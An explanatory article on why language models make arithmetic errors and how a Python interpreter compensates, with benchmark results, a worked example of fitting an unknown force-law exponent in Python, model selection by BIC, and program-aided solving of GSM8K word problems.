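# How a Python interpreter makes up for imprecise arithmetic in language models

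## Why language models compute imprecisely and what a Python interpreter adds

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which piece of text comes next. It generates all its output through this prediction, including the product of two numbers. These models can often set out a long calculation correctly but then get one of the multiplications wrong. Developers therefore connect many of them to a Python interpreter (or code interpreter), a program that runs Python code the model writes and returns the printed output to the model as text. The practice grew out of research on program-aided language models that appeared in 2023, and commercial assistants now often use such tools for large calculations.

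A Python interpreter clearly helps a language model with a plain sum. The benefit is less clear in scientific work, where a model may have to test a hypothesis, fit an equation's constants to measurements or search for an unknown exponent. The obstacle there may be imprecise multiplication, or it may be choosing the equation or the next measurement, and exact arithmetic doesn't help with either choice. Understanding how a model produces a number helps to tell these cases apart.

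### Digits as tokens

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a group of digits. To produce a token, it passes all the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, each of which transforms long lists of numbers, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token, often the most probable, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The model therefore writes a long number in pieces, from left to right.

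Language models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. According to *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), every integer up to 999 is a single token for Llama, Meta's family of open models, while the limit is 520 for GPT-J and 530 for Pythia, two older research models. Longer numbers take several tokens. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI-rithmetic* that OpenAI's GPT-5 splits them from the left into groups of three, with any remaining one or two digits at the end. Google's Gemma 3 makes each digit a separate token. Under GPT-5's scheme, 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, and 12345 becomes 123 and 45. The token 123 stands for 1,230,000 in the first number and 12,300 in the second, and the model has to infer which from the number of digits that follow.

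Language models also have trouble with addition because they write the answer from left to right, while carries move from right to left. Changing 4999 + 5000 to 4999 + 5001 changes every digit of the answer, from 9999 to 10000. A person adding on paper starts with the units and knows the carries by the time they reach the leading digit, but a model has to write the leading digit first.

A language model also lacks a register, the small store where a processor keeps an intermediate result exactly until the next step uses it. The model holds partial results either as patterns of activity in its layers, which may not be exact, or as digits it has already written out. Writing them out helps a great deal. The steps a model writes before it answers are called its chain of thought, and a reasoning model is one that developers have trained, mostly by reinforcement learning (training by reward), to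 write long chains.

But each written step is again a prediction. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) contains a clear case, a six-layer model with about 10.6 million adjustable numbers. It got the single-digit products right and put the correct number of zeros behind them, then failed on the last line, where the format required it to add up to nine terms in one go. Its score on multi-digit multiplication was 0.0%. A much larger model can stumble over much less. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B had to work out 62 × 79 by long multiplication. It wrote both partial products correctly, 558 and 4340, and gave their sum as 4858 instead of 4898. (After further reinforcement learning it got this one right.)

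### Inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to work out what each part of a trained network does. Since 2024, several groups have studied how these networks do arithmetic, and the methods they found only partly resemble the one taught in school.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied two sizes of Llama 3 along with Pythia and GPT-J. The team ran a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", replaced the output of one component with its output for a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. Large changes identified the components that mattered, which narrowed the calculation down to roughly 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the total. One of these neurons responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the probability of the number tokens in that range. Others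 respond to an operand of a certain size, or to a pattern in both operands. No single neuron computes 226 − 68, but enough of them raise the probability of 158 to make it the most likely answer. The team could classify 91% of the most important neurons as simple rules of this sort and called the whole arrangement a "bag of heuristics". The prompts covered only numbers that fit into a single token, so the result applies only indirectly to long numbers, by describing the parts from which a longer calculation has to start.

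Other work finds that models compute an answer's approximate size and its exact digits separately. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier finding that one model uses two pathways, one to estimate the result's approximate size and one to produce the exact unit digit. Their own experiments point to separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a three-digit number as one token. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix. Position along the axis can encode size, and the angle around it can encode a remainder, such as the last digit. To add, the models appear to combine the two numbers' angles much as one adds hours on a clock face. It remains unclear how far these accounts describe the same mechanism.

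They do rule out one simple explanation, that models merely look up stored sums. Maltoni and Ferrara (2023) tested this more directly in an older experiment, described in *Arithmetic with Language Models*. They trained a very small model on three quarters of all possible additions of two seven-digit binary numbers, and it solved the remaining quarter almost perfectly after fewer than 50 passes through the data. When they replaced the answers with random ones, which a model can only memorise, it reached 87.8% accuracy on the training examples after 1,000 passes and had no useful accuracy on new ones.

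The errors fit this picture of approximate size and separately handled digits. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave small open models 16,991 multiplications, from one digit by one digit up to three digits by four. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right, and its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, against 44.4% by chance. Llama and Gemma models of similar size did not show this pattern, so it is probably specific to the Qwen family.

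A 1% error that is harmless in an estimate can hide the correct exponent in a search for one. If a force falls with distance as 1/r^2.00 in one hypothesis and as 1/r^2.01 in another, predictions that agree at one distance differ by only about 0.7% at twice that distance, which is less than the average error of that small model.

### Accuracy without tools, and its price

Bie and colleagues at Google asked the leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add two random numbers of equal length, from one to 100 digits, and write only the answer. All of them became markedly less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. Two kinds of mistake explain 62.9% of GPT-5's errors and around nine tenths of Claude's and Gemini's. The model either shifts one of the numbers sideways by a few places or gets a close carry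 wrong, where a column adds up to exactly 9 or 10. GPT-5 did better when the length was a multiple of three, which left no token of only one or two digits.

Bie and colleagues propose a simple model of the carries that fits several of the systems well. It assumes that each close carry goes wrong independently with the same small probability p, so a sum with n close carries is correct with probability (1 − p)^n. About one column in five is a close carry, so a typical 75-digit sum has about 15. If p were 2%, a figure chosen here for illustration, the whole sum would be correct only 74% of the time. Small error rates compound in the same way in any long calculation.

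Chains of thought lower the risk of error but use more tokens. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (2025), Kreitner, Hager and colleagues measured accuracy and token use on 500 problems per task, with numbers of up to 15 significant digits (not counting leading and trailing zeros). They counted an answer as correct only if it matched to 15 significant digits. The table gives their results for GPT-5 at its lowest and highest reasoning settings.

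| Operation | Correct, minimal reasoning | Tokens per problem | Correct, maximal reasoning | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 76.6% | 21 | 98.4% | 3,779 |
| Multiplication | 14.2% | 21 | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| Division | 6.6% | 22 | 91.4% | 16,165 |
| Standard deviation | 3.8% | 21 | 34.4% | 19,709 |
| Powers and roots | 2.4% | 21 | 46.8% | 28,086 |

Kreitner and colleagues forbade tools in the prompt but could not see whether a commercial system used one anyway, so they treat such scores as an upper bound on accuracy without tools. Exact matching is also a strict standard. By their count of correct leading digits, GPT-5's quick answers to powers and roots had about three correct digits out of fifteen, and its long answers had about twelve. Three digits may be enough for a rough plot, but fitting usually needs more, and a search for an exponent computes powers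 repeatedly.

The models of 2026 are better, but unevenly so. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on 44 elementary number tasks covering integers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. When the numbers were longer than usual, GPT-5.4's score fell from 76.6% to 40.2%, Claude's from 82.2% to 50.0%, and that of Gemini 3 with minimal thinking from 92.5% to 63.4%. With high thinking, Gemini 3 scored 85.0% on the longer numbers, but it did slightly worse than with minimal thinking on numbers of ordinary length (86.4%) and used 6,247 tokens per request, compared with 293. The preprint's reference list still contains a reminder to check a citation before submission, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

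The best recent scores come from an informal web test, *LLM Mental Math* (2025), in which each model gets seven multiplication problems, five times each, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In the June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 30 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got 10. A year earlier, according to the accompanying post, *are llms any good at mental math*, 67 models averaged 96% on the easiest problem and 10% on a product of two seven-digit numbers, and no model solved the hardest. That last result means little because the test's JavaScript code had rounded the product in the answer key, so a correct answer would have been marked wrong.

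The strongest models can now multiply nine-digit numbers unaided. An interpreter still helps them, mainly because it needs less computation for each multiplication and can handle tasks that require thousands of them.

### The interpreter loop

With an interpreter the model still produces nothing but tokens. Some of the tokens are now a program, and other software runs it. Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, set out the exchange formally. In practice it goes like this:

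1. The user's question reaches the model together with a note that it may run Python.
2. The model writes some reasoning and then a block of code, token by token, just as it writes prose.
3. Software around the model recognises the block, pauses the model and passes the code to a sandbox, an isolated environment where a program can run without touching other systems.
4. The sandbox runs the code and captures whatever it prints, or the error message if it crashes.
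5. The software appends this output to the text, and the model continues from there, with more code or with an answer.

One such request and its reply make up a tool call. On each later turn the model works from the question and all the earlier reasoning, code and output, so it can correct a faulty program after reading the error message. Developers also train models to use tools this way. In the reinforcement learning that Payoungkhamdee and colleagues describe, a correct final answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, regardless of whether the code in between was sensible.

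The interpreter returns only text to the model. A variable that the program computes but does not print never reaches the model, and a printed number arrives as a string of tokens that the model must copy correctly into its answer. In Bie and colleagues' addition tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution stayed close to perfect up to 100 digits, usually by writing a short Python script. The remaining errors occurred when the model did not call the tool, or called it and then miscopied the result.

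### What the interpreter computes, and what it leaves open

Python stores whole numbers with as many digits as they need, so it returns the exact answer to the hardest product in the mental-arithmetic test, 121932631112635269. It normally stores numbers with a decimal point in a 64-bit format called floating point, which uses one bit for the sign, eleven for the scale and the rest for the digits, enough for about 16 significant decimal digits. JavaScript also uses this format for ordinary whole numbers, which is why the answer key was wrong. The nearest value the format can hold to that 18-digit product ends in 264 instead of 269.

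Sixteen digits are far more than most measurements have, but a careless order of operations can still lose the important ones. Kreitner and colleagues give the example of the mean of 10^14, 10^−5 and −10^14. The true value is about 0.0000033, but Python's ordinary addition gives 0 because 10^14 + 10^−5 is rounded to 10^14. The model's code can instead use exact fractions or decimals of any chosen length from Python's standard library, though these are slower.

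An interpreter's speed matters at least as much as its precision. Trying 1,000 candidate exponents on eight data points takes 8,000 powers, which a Python loop computes in a fraction of a second. At GPT-5's 28,086 tokens per power, the same search would take about 225 million tokens, and more than half of the powers would be wrong in some digit. A model would not need 15 digits for this search and could use shorter reasoning, but even a hundredth of that total would be excessive for the task. Python's numerical libraries also include least-squares fitting, which finds the constants that minimize the sum of squared differences between equation and data.

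The interpreter doesn't decide what to compute. As Ni points out, tool use only moves the difficulty, because the model must still pick the right quantities out of the question, keep their units straight and write the correct equation. For example, if a force falls as 1/r^2.3 and the model's code fits k/r^2 to the data, the program runs without crashing and returns the best possible k for the wrong law, with 16 digits. The model then has to judge from the printed numbers whether the mismatch between curve and data is measurement noise or a sign that the equation is wrong, and it can only do this if its code printed the mismatch.

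Kreitner and colleagues regard both tools and long chains of thought as "merely crutches", partly because a model that hands over every calculation cannot use intermediate numbers inside its own layers, and partly because each call takes time and can introduce errors. They instead encode any number as a single token built from its 64 floating-point bits. A small model trained this way got 97.8% of multiplications exactly right in one step, compared with 78.4% for the same model with one token per digit. On powers and standard deviations, which take several steps, the new encoding was no better than single digits, and both did poorly. It therefore does not yet replace the interpreter for the kind of calculation that fitting requires.

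Researchers studying tool use give models tools that have similar names but differ widely in what they can do. A calculator evaluates one expression and returns one number, so the model has to plan every step and copy each intermediate result into the next call, and it may miscopy each time. A Python interpreter runs whole programs, so intermediate values stay in the computer's memory and the model sees only what it chose to print. The model can loop over a thousand hypotheses in one call, but it can also write a program with a mistake in it. A ready-made fitting routine takes data and a functional form (the structure of an equation with its constants left open, such as k/r^p) and returns the best constants, often with a measure of how well they fit. The model can't get the programming wrong, because someone else has written and tested the algorithm, but it still has to guess the form and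 can examine the data only in ways the routine's designer provided for.

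## Finding an unknown exponent: a worked example

Suppose a force weakens with distance as F = k/r^p, where r is the distance, k sets the overall strength and p is an unknown exponent. Gravity and the electric force have p = 2, but some tests of language models use invented or altered laws in which p can have any value. Both k and p are free parameters, constants that have to be estimated from data. The problem is small enough to work by hand, so we can see which steps need many digits.

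### Two readings

Measure the force at two distances, r1 and r2. Dividing one force by the other removes k and leaves F1/F2 = (r2/r1)^p. Taking logarithms then gives the exponent:

p = ln(F1/F2) / ln(r2/r1)

With readings at r = 2 and r = 3, the ratio F1/F2 is 1.837 if p = 1.5 and 1.913 if p = 1.6. These differ by only 4%, so a model that divides two long numbers without a tool can easily land on the wrong one. A small error in the ratio shifts the exponent by about

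shift in p ≈ (relative error in the ratio) / ln(r2/r1)

With r = 2 and r = 3, the denominator is ln(3/2) ≈ 0.405, so a 5% error in the ratio shifts p by about 0.12, which is more than the difference between 1.5 and 1.6. With r = 1 and r = 100, the denominator is ln(100) ≈ 4.6, and the same error shifts p by only about 0.01. The ratio is now 1,000 if p = 1.5 and 1,585 if p = 1.6, so even a rough calculation can tell them apart.

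A well-chosen experiment can therefore make up for imprecise arithmetic. A model without an interpreter can make the calculation easier still by choosing distances a factor of 10 apart, because p is then the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A ratio of 39.8 gives p = 1.6, and any ratio between 10 and 100 gives a p between 1 and 2.

Measurement errors affect p in the same way as arithmetic errors. If each force has an independent relative error u, the squares of their contributions add, by what the US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls the law of propagation of uncertainty, so the uncertainty of p is √2·u / ln(r2/r1). Force measurements accurate to 1% give p to within about 0.035 for the close pair of distances and 0.003 for the wide pair.

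This assumes that the error stays at 1% of the reading however weak the force becomes. Many instruments instead have the same fixed error at every distance, and a force with p = 1.5 is 1,000 times weaker at r = 100 than at r = 1. For such an instrument, the formula puts the best second distance at only about 2.1 times the first. Taking the second reading at 100 times the first distance instead would make the uncertainty in p about fifty times larger. The right spacing depends on the instrument, and the interpreter can't account for this unless the model includes it in the code.

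Two readings are also not enough to tell whether the law has a different form, because any two positive forces give a value of p whose curve passes through both points exactly. Testing the form takes at least three readings.

### Fitting with a program

Take five readings, at r = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, with forces 10.2, 3.27, 1.10, 0.352 and 0.120. These numbers come from k = 10 and p = 1.6, with errors of up to 2% added. Taking logarithms of the law gives ln F = ln k − p ln r, a straight line with slope −p, so a program can fit the line by least squares:

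```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.optimize import curve_fit

r = np.array([1, 2, 4, 8, 16], dtype=float)
F = np.array([10.2, 3.27, 1.10, 0.352, 0.120])

slope, intercept = np.polyfit(np.log(r), np.log(F), 1)
print(-slope, np.exp(intercept))      # p = 1.603, k = 10.08
```

Statisticians call this log-log regression. It uses all the readings at once, and the answer comes from a formula, with no searching.

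A grid search is cruder but shows more. The program tries many candidate exponents and records how badly each one fits. If a candidate p is right, ln F + p ln r has the same value, ln k, at every reading, apart from noise. The spread of those values therefore measures the misfit:

```python
def misfit(p):
    c = np.log(F) + p * np.log(r)
    return np.sum((c - c.mean())**2)

grid = np.linspace(0.5, 4, 351)       # steps of 0.01
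print(min(grid, key=misfit))          # 1.60
print(misfit(1.6), misfit(5/3))       # 0.0011, 0.0202
```

The last line settles a question that comes up often in practice, whether a fitted exponent near 1.6 is "really" a neat fraction such as 5/3, which physicists know from the theory of turbulence. Here the misfit of 5/3 is about eighteen times that of 1.6. The typical gap between reading and curve is 6.4% for 5/3 and 1.5% for 1.6, and only the second agrees with the size of the noise. The weakness of a grid is that it grows quickly with the number of parameters. With 351 values for each, two parameters need about 123,000 trials and four need 15 billion. (The code above avoids a second dimension because it works out the best k for each p directly.)

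Some equations don't become straight lines under any transformation, for example k/r^p + c. These need a non-linear fit, in which the program starts from guessed values and improves them step by step. In SciPy, a standard Python library for scientific computing, the function `curve_fit` does this, usually with a method named after Levenberg and Marquardt:

```python
def law(r, k, p):
    return k / r**p

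for start in [1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 3.0]:
    (k, p), cov = curve_fit(law, r, F, p0=[F[0], start], sigma=F)
    print(start, k, p, np.sum((1 - law(r, k, p) / F)**2))
```

The argument `sigma=F` specifies that errors grow in proportion to the force. Without it, the fit would give an error of 0.1 the same weight at every distance. A 2% error at r = 1 is 0.2, more than the entire force at r = 16, so the distant readings, which constrain the exponent most, would barely affect the fit.

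Biologists, who fit power laws to body measurements, have argued about this choice for years. The review *Biological kinematics* warns that the estimated exponent depends on the regression method and recommends fitting the untransformed data. *On the use of log-transformation vs. nonlinear regression* (Xiao, White and colleagues, 2011) tested both methods on simulated data and found that neither was better in general. Log-log regression did better when errors were proportional to the quantity, and ordinary non-linear fitting did better when errors had a constant size. Both kinds of error occurred among 471 real biological power laws. A model that writes `curve_fit(law, r, F)` without considering the errors is therefore implicitly treating them as constant in size.

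### Starting points and local minima

A non-linear fit adjusts the unknowns to reduce the misfit until no small change reduces it further. It may stop at a local minimum, which is better than everything nearby but worse than a solution farther away. On a logarithmic scale, the misfit of a plain power law has only one minimum, but adding a single unknown can create others.

A search can settle on wrong values even when the exponent is known. Suppose the force comes from a source at an unknown position a on a line, with F = k/(x − a)^2. The true values are a = 0 and k = 100, so readings at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4 give 100, 25, 11.1 and 6.25. A search that starts at a = 3.5 and takes small downhill steps stays between 3 and 4, because the predicted force at x = 3 or x = 4 becomes very large as a approaches that point, and shrinking k to compensate makes the fit much worse elsewhere. The search stops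 near a = 3.45 and k = 2.9, where the sum of squared residuals (measured minus predicted values) is about 10,500, compared with 0 at the true values. A model whose code prints only a and k would get two plausible-looking numbers and no error message.

MathWorks' *MultiStart Using lsqcurvefit* fits four constants whose true values are −3, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. From one starting point, the routine returns −2.61, −0.02, 6.02 and −1.70. To fix this, the example repeats the fit from 50 starting points and keeps the best result. *Starting values*, in the documentation of the plotting program gnuplot, states that the fitting routine cannot detect a local minimum, so the user has to judge whether the result is one.

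Good starting values help a non-linear fit more than many bad ones. According to SciPy's documentation, `curve_fit` starts every parameter at 1 if the caller gives no guess. That may be far from the answer. NIST's *Starting Values for Parameters* lists better sources, including a linearized version of the equation. In the force example, the non-linear fit would start from the log-log slope, 1.603.

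NIST's *Nonlinear Regression*, a collection of test problems for fitting software, includes a data set called BoxBOD in which a local minimum makes the fit especially hard from the more distant of two starting points. NIST suggests checking a suspicious solution by restarting the search very close to it. If the search returns to the same point, that point is probably a real local minimum. If it moves away, the program has run into numerical trouble. NIST considers a wrong result without a warning worse than a correct one that the program flags as doubtful.

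Flat regions, where changing the parameters hardly changes the predictions, may be a bigger difficulty than local minima. Transtrum, Machta and Sethna (2009), in *Why are nonlinear fits so challenging?*, describe searches that get lost in such regions. They tested several methods on a sum of four exponentials, starting from deliberately awkward points. The standard Levenberg-Marquardt method reached the solution in 33% of attempts, their improved version in 65% and a general-purpose minimizer in 8%. Their example is relevant to force laws because r^−p equals e^(−p ln r), so a sum of several powers of r is a sum of exponentials in ln r. The follow-up paper, *The geometry of nonlinear least squares with applications to sloppy models* (2010), found that most fitting problems have only one or very few minima. Fitting is usually hard because many combinations of constants fit almost equally well.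 More starting points can help when a search gets lost in a poor region, but they can't show which of these combinations is correct.

### Why noise blurs neighbouring exponents

The log-log fit gave p = 1.603, with a standard error (the typical size of the error that noise causes) of about 0.0085. The value 5/3 lies more than seven standard errors away, so these readings rule it out comfortably. But the standard error depends on the spread of distances as well as on the noise:

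standard error of p = s / √(Σ(ln r − mean of ln r)²)

Here s is the typical scatter of the points around the line, about 1.9% in the example. If the five readings lay between r = 2 and r = 3 instead, evenly spaced in ln r and with the same scatter, the standard error would be 0.058. The difference between 1.6 and 5/3 is only 0.067, so the data could no longer distinguish the two values. More readings in the narrow range would eventually help, but matching the wide range would take about 47 times as many, and more precise arithmetic would not help at all.

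Researchers also have to find unknown exponents from real data. *Estimation Issues in Allometric Scaling Models* describes a long dispute over whether animals' metabolic rate is proportional to body mass raised to the power 3/4 or 2/3. Different theories predict different values, and some researchers find little evidence against 2/3.

Finding the exponent of a probability distribution, such as that of city or earthquake sizes, takes even more data. *Linear Regression for Power Law Distribution Fitting* (2023) derives a rule that estimating the exponent β to within 0.1 takes at least 400β² observations. For β = 1.6 that is about 1,000. By the same formula, estimating β to within half the distance between 1.6 and 5/3 would take about 9,200. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007), the standard text on the subject, draws samples of 100 from a power law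 and from two other distributions. All three samples looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes, and the paper's test could not rule out the power law for any of them.

### A wrong law that fits

So far the form k/r^p was correct and only the constants were uncertain. Now suppose the true law has two terms, F = 1/r² + 0.1/r, and a model reads the force without noise at r = 1 and r = 2. The readings are 1.1 and 0.3, a ratio of 3.667, so the log-ratio formula gives p = 1.874 and the fitted law is F = 1.1/r^1.874.

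| r | True force | Fitted force | Error of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5111 | 0.5144 | +0.6% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1444 | 0.1403 | −2.9% |
| 5 | 0.0600 | 0.0539 | −10% |
| 10 | 0.0200 | 0.0147 | −27% |
| 20 | 0.0075 | 0.0040 | −47% |

The wrong law is nearly exact close to the original readings, and with 1% noise no single reading at r = 1.5 could reveal the error. At r = 20 the wrong law gives about half the true force, because the 1/r term, a small correction at r = 1, is by then twice as large as the 1/r² term. The true law has no single exponent. Its local slope on logarithmic axes falls from 1.91 at r = 1 to 1.33 at r = 20 and approaches 1 as r grows.

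The easiest check is to apply the log-ratio formula to a second pair of distances. Under a power law, every doubling of the distance divides the force by the same factor, so the formula gives the same p each time. Here it gives p = 1.87 for the step from 1 to 2 and p = 1.42 for the step from 10 to 20, so the force does not follow a power law.

Checking a fit against held-out data, meaning points that were not used to make the fit, is a general method. The table shows that the location of these points matters. A held-out reading at r = 1.5 would confirm the wrong law, while one at r = 10 would refute it. Randomly setting aside a fifth of the data, as machine-learning practitioners often do, tests the fit only within the range the data already cover. Clauset and colleagues similarly note that two distributions that are indistinguishable within the range of the data may give enormously different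 predictions outside it.

Sometimes the data aren't enough to distinguish a power law from another form. Packard (2024), in *Data transformation and model selection in bivariate allometry*, reanalysed claw and body mass for 51 male fiddler crabs. A power law with exponent 1.34 (95% interval 1.24 to 1.45) and a straight line that misses the origin fitted almost equally well. Under the straight line, each added gram of body mass comes with the same added claw mass, while under the power law the added claw mass increases as the crab grows. Packard recommends fitting several forms to the untransformed data and comparing them, instead of taking logarithms first and considering only the power law.

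### Residuals

A model that runs the log-log regression on five readings of the two-term law, at r = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, gets p = 1.693. Although R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, is 0.998, the residuals in ln F are +0.09, −0.04, −0.10, −0.06 and +0.10. The readings lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle, so the true relationship curves. In the earlier example, with the correct form, the residuals were at most 0.02 and changed sign from one point to the next.

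Statisticians usually plot residuals against the variable. According to NIST's *How can I assess the sufficiency of the functional part*, systematic structure in the residuals means the form of the equation can be improved. NIST's example is a temperature sensor whose readings follow a curve, and a quadratic looks like a reasonable first choice. The quadratic's residuals swing up and down in a clear cycle, over a range about fifty times that of a more flexible fit. *Body reconstruction and size estimation of plesiosaurs* has an example on logarithmic axes, where the points for the skulls and necks of these extinct marine reptiles fall below the fitted line at both ends and above it in the middle.

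A language model that reads only text can use printed residuals instead of the plot. The code can print every residual in order of distance if there are only a handful of readings, or averages over successive ranges of distance if the data set is large. By default, `curve_fit` returns only the fitted constants and their estimated uncertainties, so the code has to compute the residuals itself.

### The Bayesian information criterion

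Adding a parameter to an equation almost always lowers the misfit, even if the parameter only follows the noise. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges for each one. Liddle (2007), in *Information criteria for astrophysical model selection*, gives the definition, written here with m for the number of free parameters and n for the number of readings:

BIC = −2 ln L + m ln n

L is the maximum likelihood, the probability (strictly, the probability density) that the equation assigns to the observed data when its constants take their best values. Lower BIC is better. If the errors are independent, normally distributed and equal in size, the first term becomes n ln(RSS/n), apart from a constant that is the same for every equation. RSS is the sum of squared residuals. *Note on Granda-Oliveros Holographic Dark Energy* (2023) writes the criterion in this form, which needs a single line of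 code:

```python
bic = n * np.log(rss / n) + m * np.log(n)
```

If the size of the measurement errors is known, the first term is instead chi-squared, found by dividing each residual by its expected error, squaring the results and adding them up.

The penalty ln n is 1.6 for five readings and 4.6 for a hundred, and an extra parameter is worth adding only if it improves the first term by more than that. Liddle explains the penalty as an approximation to a fuller Bayesian calculation, which averages the likelihood over all the values a parameter could take. An equation that fits well only when its parameters are finely tuned has a low average. The approximation works best with many readings, so with five it gives only a rough guide. By a common rule of thumb, a difference below 2 is weak evidence and one above 10 is very strong.

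The table applies the formula to the logarithms of the forces in both sets of five readings.

| Candidate | Free parameters | BIC, data from 10/r^1.6 with noise | BIC, data from 1/r² + 0.1/r |
|---|---|---|---|
| k/r^1.6 | 1 | −40.5 | −19.5 |
| k/r^(5/3) | 1 | −25.9 | −23.3 |
| k/r² | 1 | −7.8 | −10.1 |
| k/r^p | 2 | −39.2 | −22.2 |

For the first data set, an exponent of 1.6 scores best on the criterion, and 5/3 scores almost 15 points worse. This doesn't establish that the exponent is exactly 1.6, since 1.61 would score within 0.6 points of it. The comparison with the free exponent is also not quite fair if someone chose 1.6 only after seeing the fitted value of 1.603, because the formula then counts 1.6 as fixed even though it was chosen using the data.

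For the second data set, 5/3 has the lowest BIC, though it has nothing to do with the law. Its lead over the free exponent is only 1.1, but a language model that picks the lowest BIC would report this familiar textbook fraction, and nothing in the column shows that all four candidates are wrong. *Power law cosmology model comparison with CMB scale information* (2016) warns that the related Akaike criterion still ranks one model best when all the candidates are poor. Liddle notes that with enough data BIC gives full support to the best candidate even if it isn't true.

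Adding a/r² + b/r to the list would change the outcome. It has two free parameters, like k/r^p, so both models have the same BIC penalty, and it fits the noise-free readings exactly. Even with 1.5% noise, its BIC would be lower by about 17.

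## School word problems: from large gains to a net cost

Solving a school word problem means turning a story into a formula and then doing the arithmetic. An interpreter takes over only the arithmetic, so its value depends on how often the model gets that part wrong. The standard test set, GSM8K, contains grade-school problems that take two to eight steps. In 2022, letting Python do the arithmetic raised one model's score on GSM8K by 6 points, and by 38 points on a version with large numbers. In a 2026 experiment, a calculator lowered the scores of three newer models on problems from the same set by 14 to 33 points.

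### Programs in place of sums

Two research groups published the same idea almost simultaneously: Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, and Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. Both worked mainly with Codex, an OpenAI model for program code, and did not train it any further. They placed a few solved examples in front of each new question, and the model continued in the same style. In ordinary chain-of-thought prompting the examples explain the solution in sentences and include the results of the sums. In the new method the examples were programs. In one of them, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, and the question is how much money she has left. The solution looks roughly like this:

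```python
money_at_start = 23
bagels = 5
price_per_bagel = 3
money_spent = bagels * price_per_bagel
answer = money_at_start - money_spent
```

Gao and colleagues left the result, 8, out of the example. For a new question, Codex wrote a similar program, and Python ran it once and returned the answer. That output never went back to Codex, so their main experiments did not use the interpreter loop.

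| Test | Chain of thought | Program run by Python |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Codex (Gao and colleagues) | 65.6% | 72.0% |
| GSM8K with large numbers, Codex (Gao and colleagues) | 23.1% | 61.2% |
| GSM8K, Codex (Chen and colleagues) | 63.1% | 71.6% |
| FinQA, questions on financial reports, Codex (Chen and colleagues) | 40.4% | 64.5% |
| GSM8K, GPT-4 (Chen and colleagues) | 92.0% | 97.2% |

The gain was largest on problems with large numbers. Chen and colleagues attributed the 24-point difference on FinQA mainly to miscalculations with numbers in the millions. The difference appeared even though they accepted chain-of-thought answers that were off by up to 0.1%.

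About half the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8. To test the effect of larger numbers, Gao and colleagues built a harder version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits, leaving the story and formula unchanged. For most questions, they got the new answer by taking a program that had solved the original, changing the number and running it again. The answer key therefore came largely from the method under test. This may slightly favour that method, although all 25 programs they checked by hand were correct.

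Chain of thought lost about two thirds of its score on this version. Large numbers might have confused the model about the story, so Gao and colleagues compared its written reasoning on 25 questions before and after the change. In 16 cases it was nearly identical. One of these questions concerns a bumper-car rink with 12 red cars, two fewer green cars than red, three times as many blue cars as green and 75 cars in all, and the task is to find the number of yellow cars. With 9,318,738 red cars in place of 12, the model still worked out the green and blue cars correctly. It then subtracted all three numbers from 75 and wrote −55,828,829, where the correct result is −46,593,607. (A rink can't have a negative number of cars, so the replacement sometimes produced nonsense.)

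In a second check, Gao and colleagues tested whether the gain came from the interpreter or from the style of the prompt. They had Codex write the program and then state the result itself, without running the code. Codex solved 23.2% of GSM8K this way, compared with 72.0% when Python ran the program and 19.7% when the model answered with no intermediate steps, so writing code helped little unless the code was run.

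### What Python did not take over

Python executed the formula, but Codex still had to find it. Even with perfect arithmetic, Codex failed on 28% of GSM8K.

Chen and colleagues looked at such failures in a set of questions about tables and text from financial reports. Of 198 answers marked wrong, 47% came from programs that used a wrong value from the report, 33% from programs that set up the wrong calculation and 15% from programs with both faults, neither of which is an arithmetic error. The researchers judged the remaining 5% to be correct after all.

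The program also helped Codex to reason, much as a written explanation would. When Gao and colleagues replaced meaningful names such as `money_spent` with single letters, the score fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, although the names don't affect what Python computes. Adding comments that explained each letter raised it to 69.0%. The score fell to 47.8% when they asked for the whole solution as a single expression, such as `23 - 5 * 3`, so Codex evidently needed to work through the story one quantity at a time. In a similar comparison, Chen and colleagues got 45.8% for single equations.

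A plain calculator helped much less than Python. Chen and colleagues tried software that recalculated the sums in an ordinary chain of thought, and it raised Codex from 63.1% to only 65.4%. They attribute the small gain to the software's rigid rules for finding sums, which missed many of them. Another reason may be that writing a program changes how the model lays out the problem, which correcting finished sums doesn't do.

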